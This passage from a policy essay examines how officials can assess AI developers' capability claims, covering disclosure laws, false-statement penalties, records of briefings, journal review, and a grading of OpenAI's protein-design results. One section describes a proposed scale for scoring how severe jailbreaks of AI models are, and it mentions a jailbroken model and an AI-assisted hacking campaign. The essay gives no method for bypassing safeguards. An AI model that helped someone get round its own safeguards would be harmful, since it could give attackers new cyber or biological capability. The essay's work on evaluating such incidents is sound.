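Such a form would have required OpenAI to report the adapted harness alongside its 99.9% score for GPT-6 Astra, and Anthropic to state what the "80-90%" in its threat report was a percentage of. It would not reveal a developer's lies or unnoticed mistakes.

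### Why disclosure is not enough

Disclosure may also change very little. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, examined laws that make developers describe their training data, and found three gaps:

- The specification gap: the law asks for facts that cannot serve its purpose. New York's basic list has the same problem if the purpose is to let outsiders judge a capability claim.
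- The enforcement gap: nobody can confirm that the disclosure is accurate. Someone who can only send questions to a model cannot tell whether people consented to the use of their data.
- The impact gap: the disclosure is accurate but nobody behaves differently. Shen and colleagues cite work finding that most people neither understand nor use the information that companies must give them.

The enforcement gap is narrower for capability claims because an outsider with access to the model can at least rerun a test. New York will also have an office in its Department of Financial Services to assess large developers and report each year, according to Government Technology. Illinois went further in July 2026 by becoming the first state to require third-party audits of AI models (Bailey, 2026, *America Is Improvising Its Way Through AI Governance*).

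The impact gap is harder to close. Senators Hassan and Ernst had access to Anthropic's caveats in 2025 but left them out of their letter. A form will probably matter only if leaving it incomplete has consequences. An agency could commit in advance not to base a binding restriction on a claim with missing items unless it explains in writing why it could not wait. This would still allow emergency action and would leave a document for a court or committee to review.

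### Penalties for false statements

California and New York both prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. California's SB 53, as AGORA reproduces it, defines catastrophic risk as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model doing one of a few listed things, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. The hacking campaign that Anthropic reported in 2025 would probably not have qualified, because people approved its main steps and nobody reported damage on that scale.

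California's legislators weakened the ban before passing it. According to a California State Assembly analysis, amendments exempted statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. New York's penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. These fines are small for companies that spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model. The good-faith exemption is sensible, though, because a company shouldn't have to fear a fine for an honest early warning that turns out to be wrong.

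Both laws require companies to publish safety frameworks, and SB 53 also bans false statements about whether a company is following its own framework. A vague framework is hard to violate, and Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that the largest developers' frameworks sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits and clear decision-making authority.

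Investors can sue over a wider range of claims. *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk* (Pao, Brien and Quinn, 2026) describes a case against General Motors and its self-driving car company, Cruise. Executives had said that the cars were "fully driverless" and had "Level 4 autonomy". The court let investors sue over "Level 4 autonomy" but not "fully driverless". "Level 4" has a published engineering definition that the court could compare with the facts, while "fully driverless" meant only that nobody was sitting in the driver's seat.

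Pao and colleagues, partners at a law firm, therefore advise companies to prefer plain, nontechnical language in public. This is good legal advice, but officials need companies to be specific. Liability alone encourages companies to be vague or silent, so it works better alongside a compulsory form that requires specific answers.

Officials could also check a company's public statements against its mandatory reports to regulators, as the court did in the Cruise case. After a Cruise car hit a pedestrian in October 2023 and dragged her about 20 feet, the company publicly suggested that the car had stopped on impact, but its reports had to describe what really happened. AI laws will make similar comparisons possible. New York will require confidential risk summaries every three months and reports of critical safety incidents within 72 hours (California allows 15 days). An official who receives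 these could do the check in an afternoon, much as METR compared the two versions of Anthropic's risk report.

Lawsuits are too slow to inform a decision. Investors sued in December 2023, and the court took until March 2025 to rule that key parts of the case could go ahead. Penalties can deter false claims, but they don't otherwise help an official who has a day to decide.

### Writing down what officials were told

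The April bank meeting left no official record. The proposal in the Yale Journal on Regulation would have the Treasury, the Federal Reserve and two other bank regulators issue joint guidance with CISA on when officials should call such a meeting and who must attend. The agencies would then have to send a written summary to everyone who came, and each institution would pass it to its board's risk committee and document its response. Such guidance does not need a public comment period, so the agencies could adopt it fairly quickly.

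The proposal is mainly about legal exposure. If one of the banks suffers a serious break-in, its directors may have to show in court what the government had warned them about, and at present they could rely only on memory. The summaries would stay confidential, so outsiders could not use them to check the developer's claim. One condition for calling a meeting is a "credible technical assessment" that a model is far ahead of earlier ones. The proposal does not specify who should make this assessment, which in April would almost certainly have come from Anthropic.

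Officials could fix this by writing a slightly longer note that records who made the claim, whether anyone in the government saw logs or only a presentation, how many attempts the result took, and what the officials asked. Someone present could write it the same day. The agency could give congressional committees a copy at once and publish it after the software flaws are patched.

Agencies may resist, because lawyers can demand written records and a record can limit what officials do next time. The Yale Journal on Regulation piece argues that attendees are already acting on their own versions of what they heard, which the agencies cannot correct. That seems right, but a rule about meetings is easy to avoid. For example, Amazon's warning about Fable 5 reached the White House during a call about something else. It would be safer to require any official who acts on an unpublished claim to write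 down what the claim was.

### A scale for jailbreaks

In June 2026, officials and Anthropic had no common way to describe how serious the Fable 5 jailbreak was. Anthropic has since published a draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it was developing with other companies. It has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), each meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

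Anthropic scores a jailbreak on four criteria: how far it takes attackers beyond the tools they already have, how many kinds of attack it works for, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily someone could find it. The sum of the scores sets a minimum level, which reviewers can raise but not lower. If the jailbreak gives attackers nothing new, scoring stops at CJS-0.

Anthropic illustrates the first point with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw just before it became public in December 2021 would have been serious, but the same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects Log4Shell.

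If Anthropic is right that even its small Haiku 4.5 model could do everything the jailbroken Fable 5 did, the jailbreak was a CJS-0 on the scale. If the jailbreak also worked on tasks that only Mythos 5 could do, it might have been near the top. Using the scale would not have settled the argument, but it would have shown both sides that they needed to test the jailbreak on those tasks.

Adding the scores together is a weakness because a well-known trick that helps attackers slightly can get the same total as a secret one that helps them enormously, even though governments should respond to the two differently. The think tank CNAS proposed a similar list in *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), while Fable 5 was still offline. That list includes depth, meaning whether a jailbreak works for one answer, a whole conversation or a long task that the model carries out by itself. Anthropic's draft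 doesn't score depth separately but probably should, since a long task is closer to a real attack.

Who does the scoring matters more. CNAS wants CAISI and the NSA to receive reports of jailbreaks, reproduce them and try them on other companies' models. Gleave, who runs a nonprofit that tests models for many developers, gives a reason not to leave scoring to them. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, he reports that developers listen but dispute the severity of findings and decide alone when to fix them. The NSA is not an ideal judge either, because it wanted export controls on Anthropic's models before the jailbreak appeared. The developer and CAISI could score each case separately and publish both numbers, which would at least show where they disagreed. For simple tasks like those in Amazon's report, that could take a day.

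Bailey would link each level to a response chosen in advance, which would make decisions more predictable. It would also give developers a stronger reason to argue for low scores and their rivals a reason to argue for high ones, so the second scorer would be more important.

### Advisers who read the evidence

Legislators also have advisers who can assess claims. The Congressional Research Service can answer a question in days, but it reads studies and does not run tests. Its 2025 briefing on AI and work presented the discredited MIT preprint as an ordinary finding. A short label beside each source, in this case "preprint, private data, unnamed company", might have made a careful reader hesitate.

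The UK's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology writes short briefings for both Houses and has outside experts review them, a process that usually takes months. A materials scientist on such a review might well have noticed the problems in the MIT preprint that economists missed.

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to study bigger questions, with its own technical staff and a governing board split equally between the parties. Its studies often took a year or more, and slowness was one of the complaints against it when a new Republican majority stopped its funding in 1995. The GAO now does some of this work. A revived office could not have assessed Mythos Preview in April, but it could have spent the year before working out which tests predict a model's ability to attack a well-defended bank. Nobody had done that when the Treasury called the banks in.

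The International AI Safety Report does a similar job for many governments at once. Its first full edition, in January 2025, accepted sources that had not been peer reviewed, because the field moves too fast to exclude them. To count as high quality, a source was supposed to make an original contribution, engage with earlier research, explain its methods, state its limits, discuss objections fairly and have had some influence on other researchers.

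These rules are reasonable, and they let the report use company documents and preprints without treating them all as equal. But they mostly concern how a source is written. The MIT preprint would have met nearly all of them, since it was original, well referenced, detailed and influential. Checking whether anyone outside the project had seen the data would have caught the problem. The report is also slow, coming out about once a year, though its editors began adding shorter updates in late 2025.

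### What *Nature*'s reviewers changed

DeepSeek-R1 is the best test so far of what journal publication can add to a capability claim. DeepSeek submitted its paper on the model to *Nature* in February 2025, three and a half weeks after the model's release. The journal accepted the paper in July and published it in September.

Eight experts reviewed DeepSeek's paper on R1. In response to their comments, DeepSeek removed some language that made the model sound human and added details about its training data and safety. Reviewers also asked about contamination and about suspicions that R1 had learned from the output of OpenAI's models. DeepSeek explained how it had filtered its data and denied copying OpenAI's reasoning, though it acknowledged that text from the web could include some AI-generated answers.

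Most of these changes concerned the description of the model. They made the paper more useful to a policymaker, especially the safety results, which a company might prefer to leave out. The reviewers could not verify the denial about OpenAI, and nobody repeated the training. But anyone could download R1 and test it, as outsiders had been doing for months. Reviewers would not have that advantage with most American models.

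DeepSeek also released an updated R1 in May, while the original was still with the reviewers. Journals could avoid this problem by reviewing the test instead of the result. Some already accept "registered reports", in which reviewers approve the method before researchers collect any data. Reviewers could spend five months on a hacking test once, and developers or government laboratories could then run the approved version on each new model in days.

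### Could a private model meet the "gold standard"?

The United States already has a general rule about scientific evidence in government, Executive Order 14303, "Restoring Gold Standard Science", which President Trump signed in May 2025. It tells federal agencies to use science that is reproducible, transparent, open about error and uncertainty, collaborative, sceptical of its own assumptions, possible to prove wrong, reviewed by unbiased peers, accepting of negative results, and free of conflicts of interest.

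A good system card could meet some of these tests by reporting margins of error and failed attempts, and by stating claims precisely enough for someone to disprove them. But it would fail the conflict-of-interest test because the developer sells the model. System cards also usually fail on peer review, and outsiders cannot reproduce results from a model they cannot run. An agency that took the order literally would have had to ignore Anthropic's warning about Mythos Preview, including the part about exploits, which proved largely accurate.

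The order also directs agencies to publish the data and models behind scientific information that has a major effect on policy, with exceptions for national security and confidential business information. Those exceptions would cover much of the evidence about dangerous capabilities. So officials who applied the tests strictly would exclude almost every developer's evidence, but they could also use the exceptions to keep almost all of it secret. A year after the order, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on two models without publishing any of the evidence.

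This lets officials be strict about claims they dislike and lenient about the rest. Many scientists objected to the order for this reason, since it puts political appointees in charge of handling alleged violations.

The nine tests would work better as a checklist than as a condition for using evidence. Each time an agency relied on a capability claim, it would say which tests the claim met. CAISI could improve a claim's result by repeating the developer's evaluation and having a separate team review it, even if some details had to stay secret.

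### Grading a claim about proteins

On 24 November 2026, OpenAI announced in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* that its general-purpose models could design proteins using reasoning and code. In the main experiment, GPT-6.2 designed small proteins meant to attach to five medically important human proteins. A partner company, Onava, made 322 of the designs and found evidence that 35, or 10.9%, attached to their targets.

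| Piece of the claim | What OpenAI reported | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Version | GPT-6.2 in the main experiment, an unreleased model for some computer tests | Clear, but easy to mix up |
| Setup | GPT-6.2 proposed shapes, and specialised models did the rest | Good |
| Score | 35 of 322 designs, with at least one for each target | Good overall, weak for one target |
| Comparison | No specialised system tested side by side in the lab | Weak |
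| Inference | A general model can do part of a specialist's job | Good for "part", poor for anything broader |

The version matters because the laboratory result and the best results on computer tests came from different models. On a benchmark called MotifBench, 43.7% of the designs from OpenAI's newest internal model met the requirements, compared with 27.8% for RFdiffusion, a specialised system. GPT-6.2, which produced the laboratory result, scored slightly below RFdiffusion. These figures come from 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构，实验成功率仍落后于专用模型* (2026), a Chinese news report.

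OpenAI disclosed its use of three specialised models. SolubleMPNN chose the amino acids (the building blocks of a protein), and the other two filtered the candidates before any went to the laboratory. The 10.9% is therefore a share of designs that had already passed these filters. Reports can easily lose this detail: *OpenAI Says GPT-6 Can Design Proteins* (Faisal, 2026) describes the campaign as run "without a specialised biology model in the loop", but names all three models a few paragraphs later.

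The overall score of 35 successes in 322 is fairly solid. Its Wilson interval is about 8% to 15%, although the true uncertainty is larger because the successes were spread unevenly across targets. One target, IL-17A, produced 18 of the 35, and another, TrkA, produced only one. If Onava tested about 64 designs for each target and its test gave a false positive 1% of the time (both numbers are assumptions), a set of 64 useless designs would produce at least one apparent success nearly half the time. "Four targets, and possibly a fifth" would be a safer summary until someone repeats the TrkA result.

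News reports compared the 10.9% with the 19% in the original RFdiffusion paper, but the two teams ran separate experiments, so the comparison is only rough. Anthropic's more recent experiment, in August, used Claude to run a set of specialised tools. Outside laboratories tested the resulting 1,320 designs for 15 targets, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Says Claude Designed Protein Binders Validated in Lab Tests* (2026). *Claude Definitely Didn't Solve Protein Design. That's Kind of the Point* (Horsman, 2026) gives hit rates of about 22 to 35%, with successes for 14 targets. Anthropic also released its prompt, the computer output and the experimental data, which makes its claim easier to check.

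None of these comparisons measures how much GPT-6.2 contributed. Measuring that would require giving the same specialised models shapes from another source, such as RFdiffusion, and testing both sets against the same targets in the same laboratory. GPT-6.2 would have matched a specialist tool at that step if the tool's shapes did equally well, but would have added almost nothing if random shapes did too.

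Policymakers could go most wrong in what they infer from a capability claim. OpenAI called its preprint *GPT-6 as a Universal Foundation Model for Protein Biology*, but its best model scored 0.38 out of 1 at predicting a protein's structure from its sequence, while the specialised ESMFold2 scored 0.93. Designing a protein that attaches to a target is also only an early step towards a medicine. Faisal notes that the preprint gives no figures for how tightly the proteins attach, how well they work or how toxic they are. OpenAI itself calls the work a proof of concept.

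This evidence is good enough to cite in a speech, provided the speaker mentions the specialised models. It would also justify a small grant for independent replication and a letter asking OpenAI for the sequences and the number of designs tested per target. Horsman guesses that Anthropic spent more than $100,000 on laboratory tests, or at least $76 a design. At that rate, retesting all 322 of OpenAI's designs would cost about $25,000.

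The claim also supports including protein design in safety tests before release, since a model that helps design medicines might also help someone design a harmful protein. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* shows that outside testers have already begun doing this. With OpenAI's biological content filters switched off, that earlier model did very well at carrying out protein-design work.

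It would not justify restricting GPT-6.2, because the experiment involved no dangerous proteins and specialised tools that do the same job are already openly available. It also would not justify cutting public money for those tools on the grounds that general models have replaced them, because GPT-6.2 needed three of them to get its result.
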